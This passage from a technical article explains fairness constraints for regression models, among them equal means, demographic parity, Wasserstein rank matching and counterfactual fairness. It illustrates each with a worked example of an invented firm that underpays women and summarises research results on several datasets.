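| 20% limit, ridge penalty | 45 | 45 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Fair pay, for comparison | 48 | 48 | 4 | 18 | 0 |

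The ridge model's only error is that it predicts 3 too low for everyone, so it gets every difference between employees right. This result depends on setting the limit at 20%, a figure that comes from fair pay and not from the payroll. With a limit of 5%, the model would give women about 2.2 more than equally experienced men, and with 40%, about 2.5 less.

Scutari and colleagues report that their method fit and predicted better on six datasets than earlier methods, including that of Komiyama and colleagues, at the same level of fairness. This is a little surprising, because the older method should by design have the lowest training error for a given limit, as it does in the firm. They also found that Komiyama and colleagues had used a ridge penalty when removing the attribute from the inputs, which removes too little. If the firm subtracted only part of the two-year difference in experience,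 the remainder would still reveal something about gender, and the calculated share of variance would be wrong.

### Changing the recorded outcomes

Developers can also equalise the averages in the training data before fitting a model. Mohamed and Schuller (2022) do this in *Normalise for Fairness* by normalising the recorded outcomes to counter label bias. They used 10,000 fifteen-second video clips of people speaking. Paid annotators had compared pairs of clips and judged which speaker showed more of each personality trait and which was more suitable for a job interview. The resulting scores slightly favoured women and white people and disfavoured African Americans.

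Mohamed and Schuller found that normalisation reduced the disparities more than giving extra weight to under-represented groups did. Extra weight does not change what the annotators thought of the people in the clips. Normalisation also harmed accuracy less than adversarial training, which is meant to hide the protected attribute from the model. But some of the group differences may be real. Mohamed and Schuller cite research in which women score higher than men on self-reported agreeableness and neuroticism, and normalisation would erase those differences too.

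In the firm, normalisation means adding 5 to each woman's recorded salary and subtracting 5 from each man's. A model with access to gender then learns the equal-means rule, but a group-blind model does not, because experience still predicts pay within each group. The group-blind model learns 30.6 + 1.6 × years, and its predictions average 46.6 for men and 43.4 for women. Equal averages in the training data therefore do not ensure equal average predictions.

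### Equal averages and unequal spread

Now suppose, as in an earlier variation, that the firm pays men 2 for each year of experience and women only 1.25. A model with a separate slope for each group can satisfy equal means with

men: 45 + 2 × (years − 10),
women: 45 + 1.25 × (years − 8).

Predicted pay averages 45 for both groups, but its standard deviation is 4 for men and 2.5 for women. If experience follows a bell curve and the firm considers people for senior posts when their predicted pay exceeds 50, about 10.6% of men and 2.3% of women qualify. At a threshold of 55, about one man in 160 and one woman in 30,000 qualify. The constraint does not change how much the firm undervalues women's experience.

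A second measure that Calders and colleagues introduced would also fail to detect the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen member of the other, and its ideal value is one-half. Here it is exactly one-half because both distributions are symmetric around 45.

Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint*, divide total unfairness into the variance of the groups' average predictions and the variance of the groups' standard deviations. In this example, the first is zero and the second is about 0.56. They also divide the difference in averages into a direct part, from the protected attribute's own coefficient, an indirect part, from inputs whose averages differ between groups, and an interaction between the two. For the original biased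 model, these are 9, 4 and 12. This breakdown helps an auditor see where a gap comes from. However, Tierny and colleagues class the indirect part as bias, although in this firm it comes entirely from experience, which is a fair reason for higher pay.

Equal averages still allow predictions for different groups to differ in spread, which some researchers consider an advantage. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, argue that an organisation may want comparable average credit scores or salary recommendations without requiring identical distributions, a stricter condition that can reduce accuracy further. Their method extends the equal-means constraint to neural networks and continuous attributes. During training, a second model repeatedly estimates how the average prediction varies with the protected attribute, and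 the first model is penalised for that variation. On 21 partly synthetic datasets and on Communities and Crime, with ten demographic measures as the protected attribute, the method balanced accuracy and equal means at least as well as existing methods.

Whether unequal spread matters depends on how the firm uses the predictions. If it only forecasts each group's total wage bill, equal averages are enough. If it applies a cut-off, it could compare the share of each group that falls below it. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, develop a constraint that requires these shares to be equal at chosen thresholds and leaves the rest of the distribution free.

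## Requiring the same distribution of predictions

Demographic parity goes further than equal means. The share of men with predicted pay at or below t must equal the share of women, whatever t is:

P(f(X) ≤ t | A = man) = P(f(X) ≤ t | A = woman) for every t.

Predicted pay can take any value, so there is a condition for every possible cut-off t. For example, the equal-means model fails the condition at t = 50 because it put 10.6% of men and 2.3% of women above 50.

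A common measure of the remaining disparity is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap, the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the shares of each group's predictions that fall below the cut-off. If experience follows a bell curve in the original firm, where every woman loses 6, the biased predictions have a gap of 0.79, and fair salaries have a gap of 0.38 because men have more experience. Demographic parity requires a gap of zero, so it rules out both the fair salaries and the biased ones.

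### Turning the problem into yes-or-no questions

Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, devised a way to impose demographic parity on many kinds of model, using standard training software. (They call it statistical parity, and they also treat bounded group loss, a limit on each group's prediction error.) Their version allows a tolerance ε:

|P(f(X) ≥ z | A = a) − P(f(X) ≥ z)| ≤ ε for every group a and every cut-off z.

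The main obstacle is the infinite number of cut-offs. The algorithm gets around it as follows:

1. Divide the range of predictions into a grid, for example at every whole thousand, and round predictions to it. This leaves a finite number of conditions, and the error from rounding shrinks as the grid gets finer.
2. Replace each salary with a series of questions. Is the prediction at least 38? At least 39? Each "yes" has a cost, which is the change in squared error from answering yes instead of no. For a woman with recorded pay of 40, a "yes" at 38 lowers the squared error by 4, and a "yes" at 43 raises it by 6.
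3. Add penalties for unfairness to these costs. If too few women pass a cut-off, a "yes" there becomes cheaper for women and more expensive for men.
4. Train a classifier on the weighted questions, check which conditions it violates, adjust the penalties and train again.
5. Stop when further changes would achieve almost nothing, and combine all the models from the previous rounds. The final predictor picks one of them at random each time it makes a prediction.

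In the firm, with gender as an input and no tolerance, the right penalty is 10 at every cut-off. For a woman with recorded pay of 40, answering "yes" at cut-off z adds about 2(z − 40) to the squared error. Subtracting the penalty makes "yes" the better answer up to 45. For a man with recorded pay of 50, "yes" adds about 2(z − 50), and adding the penalty makes "yes" the better answer up to 45 as well.

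A grid of 40 values makes the training data 40 times larger. As a shortcut, Agarwal and colleagues find the value with the lowest combined cost for each person and train an ordinary regression on those values. In the firm, the woman's 40 and the man's 50 would both become 45. The shortcut isn't guaranteed to find the best model, but in their experiments it mostly did as well as the full method and ran much faster.

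They tested the algorithm on the Adult, Law School and Communities and Crime datasets. It greatly reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the crime data, where the loss was larger. On the two tasks with numerical outcomes, law students' grades and crime rates, it did better than a linear model whose predictions were merely uncorrelated with race. On Adult, where the outcome is yes or no, an earlier method for classification did slightly better.

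*Fair Regression via Plug-In Estimator and Recalibration*, a later paper by Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, compares several methods on the same data. On the crime data, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) had a squared error of 0.020 and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 0.45. Agarwal and colleagues' method cut the gap to 0.13 but raised the error to 0.029. On the law school data, it cut the gap from 0.11 to 0.04 and raised the error from 0.046 to 0.050. Chzhen and colleagues' own method produced smaller gaps on both datasets, 0.09 and 0.03, but larger errors, 0.031 and 0.061.

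Agarwal and colleagues sensibly suggest that a large loss of accuracy may point to problems in the data, which might call for less biased records or better inputs. But the size of the loss doesn't show whether there is a problem. The firm's loss would be just as large if it paid women fairly and they had five years less experience than men instead of two.

### Matching people by rank

If the model may use the protected attribute, the problem has an exact solution that needs no repeated training. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues derived it for squared error in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020). Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet independently reached a similar result in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020), which also covers predictions that consist of several numbers.

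Start with an ordinary model f that uses gender. Let Fₐ(y) be the share of group a with predictions at or below y, and let Qₐ(u) be the prediction at rank u in that group, so that Qₐ(0.5) is the median. If p_b is the share of the population in group b, the best predictor that satisfies demographic parity is

g(x, a) = Σ_b p_b × Q_b(Fₐ(f(x, a))).

The method finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in every group, and averages those predictions, weighting each by its group's size.

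A woman with ten years of experience has a biased prediction of 44, which is higher than about 84% of women's. The man at the same rank among men has twelve years of experience and a prediction of 54. Each of them gets the average, 49. A man with ten years of experience is at the median for men, so he gets 45, the average of his own prediction of 50 and the median woman's prediction of 40. The adjustment lowers every man's prediction by 5 and raises every woman's by 5.

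This is the same rule that equal means produced, because men's and women's predictions already had the same spread. The two constraints differ when the underpayment grows with experience. Matching ranks then gives

men: 45 + 1.625 × (years − 10),
women: 45 + 1.625 × (years − 8),

and about 6.2% of each group have predicted pay above 50. A year of experience is worth 2 in fair pay, so the constraint halves the undervaluation of women's experience, from 0.75 to 0.375 per year, and undervalues men's experience by the same amount. The squared error against fair pay is 13.6, compared with 14.1 under equal means and 19.1 without a constraint. Demographic parity does slightly better here than equal means because it corrects part of the difference in spread, all of which was unfair.

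Finding ranks requires people's inputs and group membership but not their recorded outcomes, so a firm could adjust an existing model with data on applicants whose pay it never set. Chzhen and colleagues break ties by adding a tiny random number to each prediction. They prove that, for any data and any original model, the expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people from the smaller group in the data used for ranking. With 10,000 people the limit is 0.06. With 100 it is about 0.6, which is too high to assure a small employer that the gap is small, although the actual gap may be much smaller than the limit.

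### The smallest possible increase in error

The rank rule comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. Suppose each man's prediction is paired with a woman's, and the cost of a pairing is the average squared difference within the pairs. The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the cost of the cheapest pairing:

W₂²(μ, ν) = min E[(U − V)²],

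where U has distribution μ, V has distribution ν, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. For single numbers such as salaries, the cheapest pairing matches the lowest with the lowest, the median with the median and so on, which gives

W₂²(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ (Q_μ(u) − Q_ν(u))² du.

Chzhen and colleagues prove that the smallest increase in squared error that demographic parity allows is

min over ν of Σₐ pₐ × W₂²(νₐ, ν),

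where νₐ is the distribution of the best unconstrained predictions in group a. The distribution ν that achieves this minimum is the Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' distributions. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

extra error = p₀p₁ × W₂²(ν₀, ν₁).

In the firm, men's predictions exceed women's by 10 at every rank, so requiring the same distribution raises the squared error against the payroll by 0.25 × 10² = 25. If the underpayment grows with experience, the average gap is still 10 but the standard deviations also differ by 1.5, so the increase is 0.25 × (10² + 1.5²), or about 25.6. Equalizing the means alone would add 25 in that case, so equalizing the spreads adds only about 0.6 more.

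The rule depends on how one measures error. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other measures. Everyone at the same rank still gets the same prediction, but it need not be the weighted average. Suppose men were 80% of the firm's staff. Under squared error, men would move down 2 and women up 8. If the developer minimised absolute error instead, and salaries followed the firm's formula exactly, men would stay where they were and women would move up the full 10. The choice of error measure, which developers usually make for statistical reasons, therefore determines which group's pay changes.

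### When the model cannot use gender

The rank rule needs each applicant's gender to make a prediction, but the firm may not have that information or may not lawfully use it. *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) studies models that work without it. The paper cites simulations in which such models lost more accuracy for the same fairness than models that use the information, and could discriminate between members of the same group. Researchers had conjectured that these models implicitly rely on estimates of the protected attribute, and later proved it for classification. The best group-blind models with equal means also rely on such estimates.

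The firm is an extreme case, since experience is its only other input. No rule under which pay always rises with experience can satisfy demographic parity, because men have more experience than women at every percentile. Predicting 45 for everybody satisfies it. So does a rule that depends only on how far a person's experience is from nine years, because men average ten years, women average eight, and the spreads are equal. That rule makes no sense as a pay policy, since someone with seven years of experience would get the same offer as someone with eleven.

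*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) lets the model draw each prediction at random, with probabilities that depend on the person's inputs. This makes it easier to match the groups' distributions, but two applicants with identical files may get different offers. Agarwal and colleagues' method has the same drawback, since its final predictor picks a model at random.

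### How much individual predictions move

A constraint on groups does not limit how much any one person's prediction can change. *Implementing Fair Regression In The Real World* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021), a study done at the insurer AXA, compares the predictions of ordinary models with those of Agarwal and colleagues' method for the same people or communities. In one experiment on the crime data, the fair model reduced the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure of disparity from 0.485 to 0.063. The average prediction fell by only 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one community's prediction fell by 0.722 and another's rose by 0.125. In some experiments on the Adult data, some people's predictions more than doubled.

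Ruf and Detyniecki point out that an insurer could hardly introduce such changes, because customers whose premiums rose sharply would leave. They propose adjusting the fair predictions afterwards. An insurer could cap every increase, lower all premiums until nobody pays more than before, or shift them so that total revenue stays the same.

For an employer, the equivalent of capping premium increases is ruling out pay cuts. Men at the firm would then keep their average of 50, while women would still rise to 45. Predictions would be exactly right for men and only 1 too low for women, so the squared error against fair pay would be 0.5, far lower than under demographic parity. However, the gap between the groups would be 5, which violates the constraint. Ruling out pay cuts works here because the firm had paid men fairly. If it had overpaid men instead of underpaying women, ruling out cuts would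 have preserved the overpayment.

The firm could also satisfy demographic parity without cutting anyone's pay if it raised all the adjusted predictions by 5, so that both groups averaged 50. Women's predictions would then be 4 too high, and the average salary would be 5 higher than in the payroll.

Shifts in the firm are modest because the gap is 10 at every rank. The rank rule also preserves the order within each group, so no woman overtakes another woman. Between groups, however, a woman gets a higher prediction than any man with less than two years more experience than her, although both should be on the same scale.

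### Allowing a limited difference

Some recent papers relax the constraint to lose less accuracy. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) lets the groups' distributions differ by up to a chosen Wasserstein distance. In the firm, a limit of ε leaves men's average prediction at 45 + ε/2 and women's at 45 − ε/2, and raises the squared error against the payroll by 0.25 × (10 − ε)², the same quadratic trade-off as with equal means.

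Wang and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in simulations. They also predicted the incomes of adults in California from 2018 census data, with race as the protected attribute. Without a constraint, the model explained 58.2% of the variation in income on a logarithmic scale. Requiring full parity between white and non-white adults reduced this by only 0.8 percentage points, and allowing about half the original gap to remain recovered about 61% of that loss.

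When Wang and colleagues compared white, Black and Asian adults, the largest remaining gap was always between Black and Asian adults, although about three quarters of the sample was white. A developer who compared each minority only with the majority would have missed this gap. The adjustment also tends to change predictions more for small groups. In a simulation with three groups, predictions for the smallest group moved almost three times as far as those for the largest.

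Allowing a tolerance can improve fairness as well as accuracy. If the firm sets the tolerance at 4, the gap that experience explains, it gets the same predictions as it would with the ridge penalty at its best setting. But a firm that chose the tolerance based on how much accuracy it was willing to lose would arrive at 4 only by luck.

The way one measures distance matters too. Wang and colleagues give exact solutions for three measures:

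- If the limit applies to the average gap across ranks, the solution subtracts the same amount from the gap at every rank, stopping at zero.
- If it applies to the root-mean-square gap, the solution shrinks all gaps by the same proportion.
- If it applies to the largest gap, the solution cuts every gap above the limit down to the limit and leaves the others alone.

Suppose the underpayment grows with experience. A man with fourteen years of experience and a woman with twelve have the same rank in their groups. Their fair salaries are 58 and 54, but on the payroll they would earn 58 and 45. With a limit of 4, the gap between their predictions falls from 13 to 7 under the first measure, 5.1 under the second and 4 under the third. An employer who limits only the average gap can therefore leave experienced women with much of their extra underpayment.

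Agarwal and colleagues' tolerance has a different weakness, because it limits differences in the share of each group above a cut-off instead of differences in salaries. If the shares may differ by 5 percentage points, a model can put 6% of men and 1% of women above the cut-off for senior posts, which makes men six times as likely to qualify.

### Parity at a threshold or in the tail

Charpentier and colleagues relax the constraint in another way, applying it only at chosen cut-offs where a decision depends on it. They note that the European Union's pay-transparency directive and British rules on gender pay gaps require employers to report medians and quartiles, so a firm might want equality at those points. Their method keeps each prediction as close as possible to the original, with a penalty for being on the wrong side of a cut-off. On simulated data and on the crime data, it reduced the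 differences around the chosen points, typically losing less accuracy than matching whole distributions.

Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require the groups' distributions of predictions to match only above a threshold. This is meant for cases such as a hospital that gives intensive monitoring only to patients with a high predicted risk. The solution averages the groups' predictions at each rank in the upper part of the distribution. Below that, it changes a prediction only if that prediction would otherwise exceed the threshold. On law school, crime and Californian housing data, raising the threshold moved the error from the level of full parity towards that of the unconstrained model, but also widened the overall gap between the groups.

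Suppose the firm considers people for senior posts when their predicted pay exceeds 50. Without a constraint, half of the men and 0.6% of the women qualify. Under fair pay, half of the men and 16% of the women would. Suppose the firm now requires that 10.6% of each group qualify, the same share as under full demographic parity.

If the firm equalises only the shares of men and women predicted above 50, the lowest-error solution lowers men with between 10 and 12.5 years of experience to exactly 50 and raises women with between 10.5 and 13 years to just above 50. Everyone else keeps their biased prediction. If the firm also requires the distributions above 50 to match, the same men drop to 50, men with more experience lose 5, and women with more than 10.5 years gain 5. Women with 10.4 and 10.6 years of experience then get 44.8 and 50.2, although their fair salaries are 50.8 and 51.2.

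| Requirement | Squared error against payroll | Squared error against fair pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 |
| Equal shares above 50 | 2.0 | 18.0 |
| Same distribution above 50 | 4.0 | 18.8 |
| Gap of at most 5 at every rank | 6.25 | 9.25 |
| Full demographic parity | 25 | 13 |

Both local constraints reduce accuracy against the payroll only slightly, but neither brings predicted pay closer to fair pay overall. About 89% of women have less than 10.5 years of experience and remain underpaid by 6. Matching the upper tail slightly increases the total error relative to fair pay, because it lowers predicted pay by 5 for experienced men whom the firm had paid fairly. The limited gap brings predictions much closer to fair pay because it changes them at every rank, as the underpayment did.

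The local constraints would suit bias that affects only part of the pay range. If the firm had paid most women fairly but held back those near the senior grades, a correction confined to the top could remove much of the unfairness and leave other salaries alone. A developer needs evidence of where the bias lies before choosing the threshold. Charpentier and colleagues warn that a poor choice may hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution, or let an organisation claim compliance without addressing the harm. They recommend publishing the chosen cut-offs and testing alternatives. In the firm, an auditor who checked only the share of each group above 50 would find equal shares, but a check of median predicted pay would reveal a gap of 10.

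## Allowing for legitimate differences between groups

In the Adult census data, men work 42.4 hours a week on average and women 36.4. If an employer paid everyone $20,000 a year, men would earn about $9.07 an hour and women $10.57. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders use these data in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* to argue that equalising pay regardless of hours creates reverse discrimination. Equal means and demographic parity also create it in the invented firm, by giving a man 4 less than a woman with the same experience. A better constraint would remove the gap of 6 that the firm unfairly imposes on women and keep the gap of 4 that comes from experience.

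### Equality among comparable people

An explanatory variable, such as hours worked, counts as a legitimate reason for outcomes to differ between groups. Žliobaitė and colleagues require it to be correlated with the protected attribute and to carry objective information about the outcome. Data can confirm that a variable meets both requirements, but not that it is a legitimate reason. For instance, they consider being a husband or a wife a poor explanation for differences in income because it is so close to gender, even though it may well predict income. They leave the choice of explanatory variables to the law or to experts in the field.

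If V stands for the explanatory variables, the constraint is

E[f | A = man, V = v] = E[f | A = woman, V = v] for every v.

In the firm, V is experience, so men and women with the same length of experience must get the same average prediction. Fair pay satisfies this constraint but violates equal means and demographic parity.

Unfortunately, so does every other rule that depends only on experience. Among the linear ones, least squares selects the rule that best fits the payroll, which is the group-blind model, 21.6 + 2.6 × years. That model keeps 1.2 of the underpayment because it gives too much weight to experience, and men have more experience.

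Žliobaitė and colleagues illustrated this problem with an invented university that has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants. Most of the women (80%) apply to medicine, which admits 15% of women and 25% of men. Most of the men (80%) apply to computer science, which admits 35% of women and 45% of men. Overall, the university admits 19% of women and 41% of men, a gap of 22 percentage points.

Measuring how much of the gap the choice of programme explains requires an estimate of each programme's admission rate without bias. Žliobaitė and colleagues average the men's and women's rates within each programme, which gives 20% for medicine and 40% for computer science. Applying these rates to both sexes leaves a gap of 12 points, which the choice of programme explains. The other 10 points are discrimination. The actual overall rates are 17% and 43%, but medicine's is low partly because most of its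 applicants are women, whom the university treats unfairly. Using the overall rates would raise the explained gap to 15.6 points, wrongly attributing 3.6 points of discrimination to the choice of programme.

### Strata and weights

With several explanatory variables, few people match on all of them. Calders and colleagues therefore used the propensity score, the probability that someone belongs to a given group given their explanatory variables. If experience in the firm follows a bell curve, someone with seven years has a 73% chance of being a woman, and someone with eleven years a 27% chance. Among people with the same propensity score, the explanatory variables have the same distribution in both groups, so matching on the score alone makes the groups comparable.

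The method estimates a score for each person, usually with a logistic regression, and sorts people into five strata by score. It then fits a regression that minimises squared error while keeping average predictions equal between groups within each stratum.

Ogura and Takeda (2020), in *Convex Fairness Constrained Model Using Causal Effect Estimators*, show that both too few and too many strata cause problems. If there are too few, people in the same stratum still differ in ways that justify different outcomes. Too many can leave a stratum with only one group, especially if one group is small or the explanatory variables nearly identify its members. A model with few inputs may also be able to satisfy all the conditions only by predicting the same value for everyone.

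This last problem arises in the firm because men have slightly more experience than women even within a stratum, and the gap varies between strata. A linear rule with one coefficient for experience and one for gender cannot offset five different gaps, so it must predict 45 for everybody. With two strata, split at nine years, a solution exists, but it predicts about 1.9 more for women than for men with the same experience.

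Ogura and Takeda replace the strata with weights. If z is a person's estimated probability of being a woman, each woman gets a weight of 1/z and each man a weight of 1/(1 − z). Seven years of experience is unusual for a man, so a man with that much counts for 3.7 and a woman for 1.4. After weighting, both groups have the same distribution of experience, and the constraint requires their weighted average predictions to be equal. A second version, called doubly robust, also uses the explanatory variables to predict each person's outcome as a man and as a woman. Given enough data, it estimates the unfair gap correctly if either the model for z or the outcome models are right.

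They tested the estimates on synthetic data with a known unfair gap. The table gives each estimate's squared error in three difficult situations.

| Situation | Difference in averages | Strata | Weights | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group makes up 80% | 48.6 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Few inputs | 9.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Explanatory variables nearly reveal the group | 110.5 | 14.9 | 21.4 | 1.6 |

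Ogura and Takeda could not tell which method was best on real data about crime and reoffending, because nobody knows how much of the gap between groups is justified.

Weighting does not, however, stop the model from overvaluing experience. In the firm, both groups have a weighted average of nine years of experience, so the constraint requires only that the coefficient on gender be zero. The result is again 21.6 + 2.6 × years. The two-stage method of Komiyama and Shimao also gives this rule if it leaves experience unadjusted. The weights would matter more if the model had other inputs, such as career breaks, that revealed gender but were not legitimate reasons for lower pay.

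### Giving everyone the average gender

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that avoids the overvaluation:

1. Fit the model with the protected attribute among the inputs, so that the other coefficients don't have to stand in for it.
2. When making predictions, give everyone the population average of that attribute instead of their own value.

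In the firm, the first step gives 30 + 2 × years − 6 for a woman. Half the staff are women, so the second step deducts 3 from everybody:

predicted pay = 27 + 2 × years.

The unfair difference of 6 disappears, but the gap of 4 explained by experience remains. A year of experience keeps its proper value of 2. The firm needs data on gender to train the model but not to make an offer, and two applicants with the same experience get the same offer.

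In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie distinguish the direct effect of using race in a prediction from the proxy effects of using inputs correlated with it. In the firm's model, the direct effect of gender is the deduction of 6, and the proxy effect is the extra 0.6 the model adds per year of experience when the developer deletes gender. Pope and Sydnor's method removes both effects and is more accurate than a ban on contentious inputs. Deleting both gender and experience would give a squared error of 41 against the payroll, compared with 9 under this method. Pope and Sydnor demonstrated the method on data from a US system that refers unemployed people to job-search assistance.

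Every prediction is still 3 below fair pay, because the method spreads the women's deduction over everyone. If women were a fifth of the staff, the shortfall would be 1.2. The firm could predict everyone's pay as if they were men, which gives 30 + 2 × years, but it would have to know that it had underpaid women rather than overpaid men.

The method also doesn't fully correct an underpayment that grows with experience. If the firm pays men 2 per year of experience and women 1.25, the averaged rule is 30 + 1.625 × years. Men and women with equal experience get equal offers, but a woman with twelve years gets 49.5 when she should get 54.

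### Causal diagrams and counterfactual fairness

The methods so far allow or disallow whole variables. A causal diagram makes it possible to distinguish the routes by which gender affects pay. It consists of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. In the firm, one arrow runs from gender directly to recorded pay, and a second path runs from gender to experience and from there to pay. The corresponding equations are

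experience = 10 − 2 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + u,
recorded pay = 30 + 2 × experience − 6 × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man).

Here u is a background variable for everything else that affects someone's experience. The direct path lowers women's pay by 6, and the path through experience lowers it by 4.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define a prediction as fair if a person would have received the same one had they belonged to another group. Formally,

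For a person in group a with features x, the constraint requires the model's prediction f(a) to have the same distribution as f(a′), the prediction if that person's group were a′: P(f(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(f(a′) = y | X = x, A = a) for every y and every group a′.

Here f(a′) is the prediction the person would have received as a member of group a′, with the same background variables. For a woman with ten years of experience, the calculation has three steps:

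1. Infer her background from what the firm knows. Women average eight years, so her u is 2.
2. Change her gender to male in the equations.
3. Work out the consequences. As a man she would have 12 years of experience.

A counterfactually fair model must therefore give this woman the same prediction as a man with twelve years of experience. The rule 27 + 2 × years fails because it gives her 47 and him 51. Counterfactual fairness blocks every path from gender to the prediction, including the one through experience.

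The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the protected attribute does not affect. In the firm, that information is u, and the best-fitting prediction is 45 + 2u. The prediction is 45 for a man with ten years of experience and 49 for a woman with the same experience.

Some people object that gender and race cannot be causes, since nobody can change them in an experiment. Kusner and colleagues regard them as shorthand for many more specific events. An experiment that changes the names on job applications, for example, tests the effect of perceived race.

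"Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example in which people of one race are more likely to drive red cars, but no more likely to have accidents. Aggressive drivers of every race also prefer red cars, so an insurer that uses car colour but not race will overcharge the group's careful drivers. A linear regression that includes race will correct for the group's preference for red cars, and its predictions will be counterfactually fair. This works because accident records, unlike the firm's payroll, are not biased against the group.

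Kusner and colleagues tested their approach on the Law School data, using admission test scores and earlier grades to predict first-year grades. They believed that race and sex affected all these measures, so no recorded input was safe to use directly. One of their fair models assumed that an unobserved variable, knowledge, influenced all the scores but was independent of race and sex. It estimated each student's knowledge and predicted first-year grades from that estimate. The other regressed test scores and earlier grades on race and sex, then predicted first-year grades from the residuals alone.

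| Model | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Remainders | 0.918 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of the model that used all the inputs. But these errors are measured against recorded grades, which Kusner and colleagues consider biased, so some or all of the loss of accuracy may not be real.

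They also compared predictions for simulated students before and after changing their race or sex. The two ordinary models' predictions changed with race but hardly with sex, because sex had little effect on the scores. The test relies on the causal model that included knowledge being correct. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete set of experiments cannot generally confirm such a model, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

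### Blocking only some paths

Blocking every path is too strict if some differences are legitimate. At Berkeley in 1973, graduate programmes admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. Within departments, admissions slightly favoured women. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that if nothing influences both sex and the other variables, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in this case. Berkeley would therefore fail to meet counterfactual fairness even if every department treated men and women identically.

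Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness block only the causal paths that someone judges unfair. In the firm, one could block the direct path from gender to pay and leave open the path through experience. This would compare a woman with ten years of experience to a man with ten years, not twelve.

Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou (2020), in *Counterfactual fairness*, developed a way to train models under this kind of constraint while working at the credit-data company Experian. They measure the direct effect of an attribute as

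E[Y | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y | A = 0, X = x],

which for women in the firm is −6 at every level of experience. This formula is valid only if no hidden factor influences both the inputs and the outcome. They construct a corrected outcome by moving each group halfway towards the other, which in the firm means adding 3 to women's pay and subtracting 3 from men's. Both groups then follow 27 + 2 × years.

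During training, one part of a penalty discourages the model from learning the direct effect. Another part discourages predictions from rising or falling more steeply with the propensity score than the corrected outcome does. In the firm, this second part would discourage the model from raising the value of experience from 2 to 2.6. Di Stefano and colleagues developed the method for yes-or-no outcomes, and it needs the protected attribute only during training.

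The method allows a path through an input only if the input was not measured before the protected attribute, does not measure a discriminatory attribute, and is relevant to the task. In a loan application, income would normally qualify, but the race of the applicant's mother would not. The list of inputs determines how much bias the method finds. If the firm left experience off the list, the method would treat the whole gap of 10 as a direct effect and remove it.

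### The dispute over demographic parity

In the firm, counterfactual fairness produces the same rule as demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this holds generally. If so, developers could achieve counterfactual fairness without a causal model.

They argue that a counterfactually fair prediction must have the same distribution in every group, as demographic parity requires, because it depends on background variables, which are independent of the protected attribute. Conversely, they argue that a prediction satisfying demographic parity counts as counterfactually fair. One can define the prediction itself to be the background variable and then predict that variable, which does not change when someone's group is changed.

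Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, accepts the first half for the basic definition, but not for path-specific versions or for models that use inputs that precede the protected attribute. Silva, who helped to write the original paper on counterfactual fairness, rejects the second half. A background variable must represent real causes of a person's circumstances, and calling a prediction a background variable does not show what would have happened to that person in another group.

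Silva's counterexample applies to the firm. The firm's equations assume that a woman with two years more experience than the average woman would, as a man, have two years more than the average man. This may not hold. Suppose the correlation between the experience people would have as women and as men is only 0.5. The woman with ten years of experience would then have an average of 11 years as a man, not 12. The rule 45 + 2u still satisfies demographic parity, but it gives her 49 as a woman and an average of 47 as a man. Even a perfect experiment on gender could not measure this correlation, because no one has a career both as a man and as a woman.

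Under the firm's original equations, the two constraints permit the same linear rules and lead to the same best prediction. But some non-linear rules satisfy only demographic parity. One sets pay by how far someone's experience is from nine years. The woman with ten years of experience is one year away, but as a man she would have twelve years and be three away.

Silva seems clearly right about the logic. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. Their theorem lets the developer choose a convenient causal model, but a model chosen for convenience provides no evidence about what would have happened to anyone.

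The first half of their argument is still useful as a test. Where the basic assumptions hold, a model that violates demographic parity cannot be counterfactually fair, and an auditor can check for a violation without a detailed causal model.

Rosenblatt and Witter also found that two simple methods for demographic parity were fairer, more accurate and faster than three methods for counterfactual fairness on several datasets. The comparison was partly unfair, because one of the three only deleted the protected attributes, while the original method uses only inputs that those attributes do not affect. Silva calls these two approaches diametrically opposite. An advantage of the simple methods is that they preserve the order of people within each group, which the other methods often changed. But they can distort pay in other ways. One rescales each group's values to the average and spread of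 all the records. In the firm, that spread includes the gap between men and women, so the method would set the value of a year of experience at 3.2.

The table compares the rules from this section in the original firm, where experience is a fair reason for higher pay.

| Method | Predicted pay | Gap in averages | Squared error against fair pay |
|---|---|---|---|
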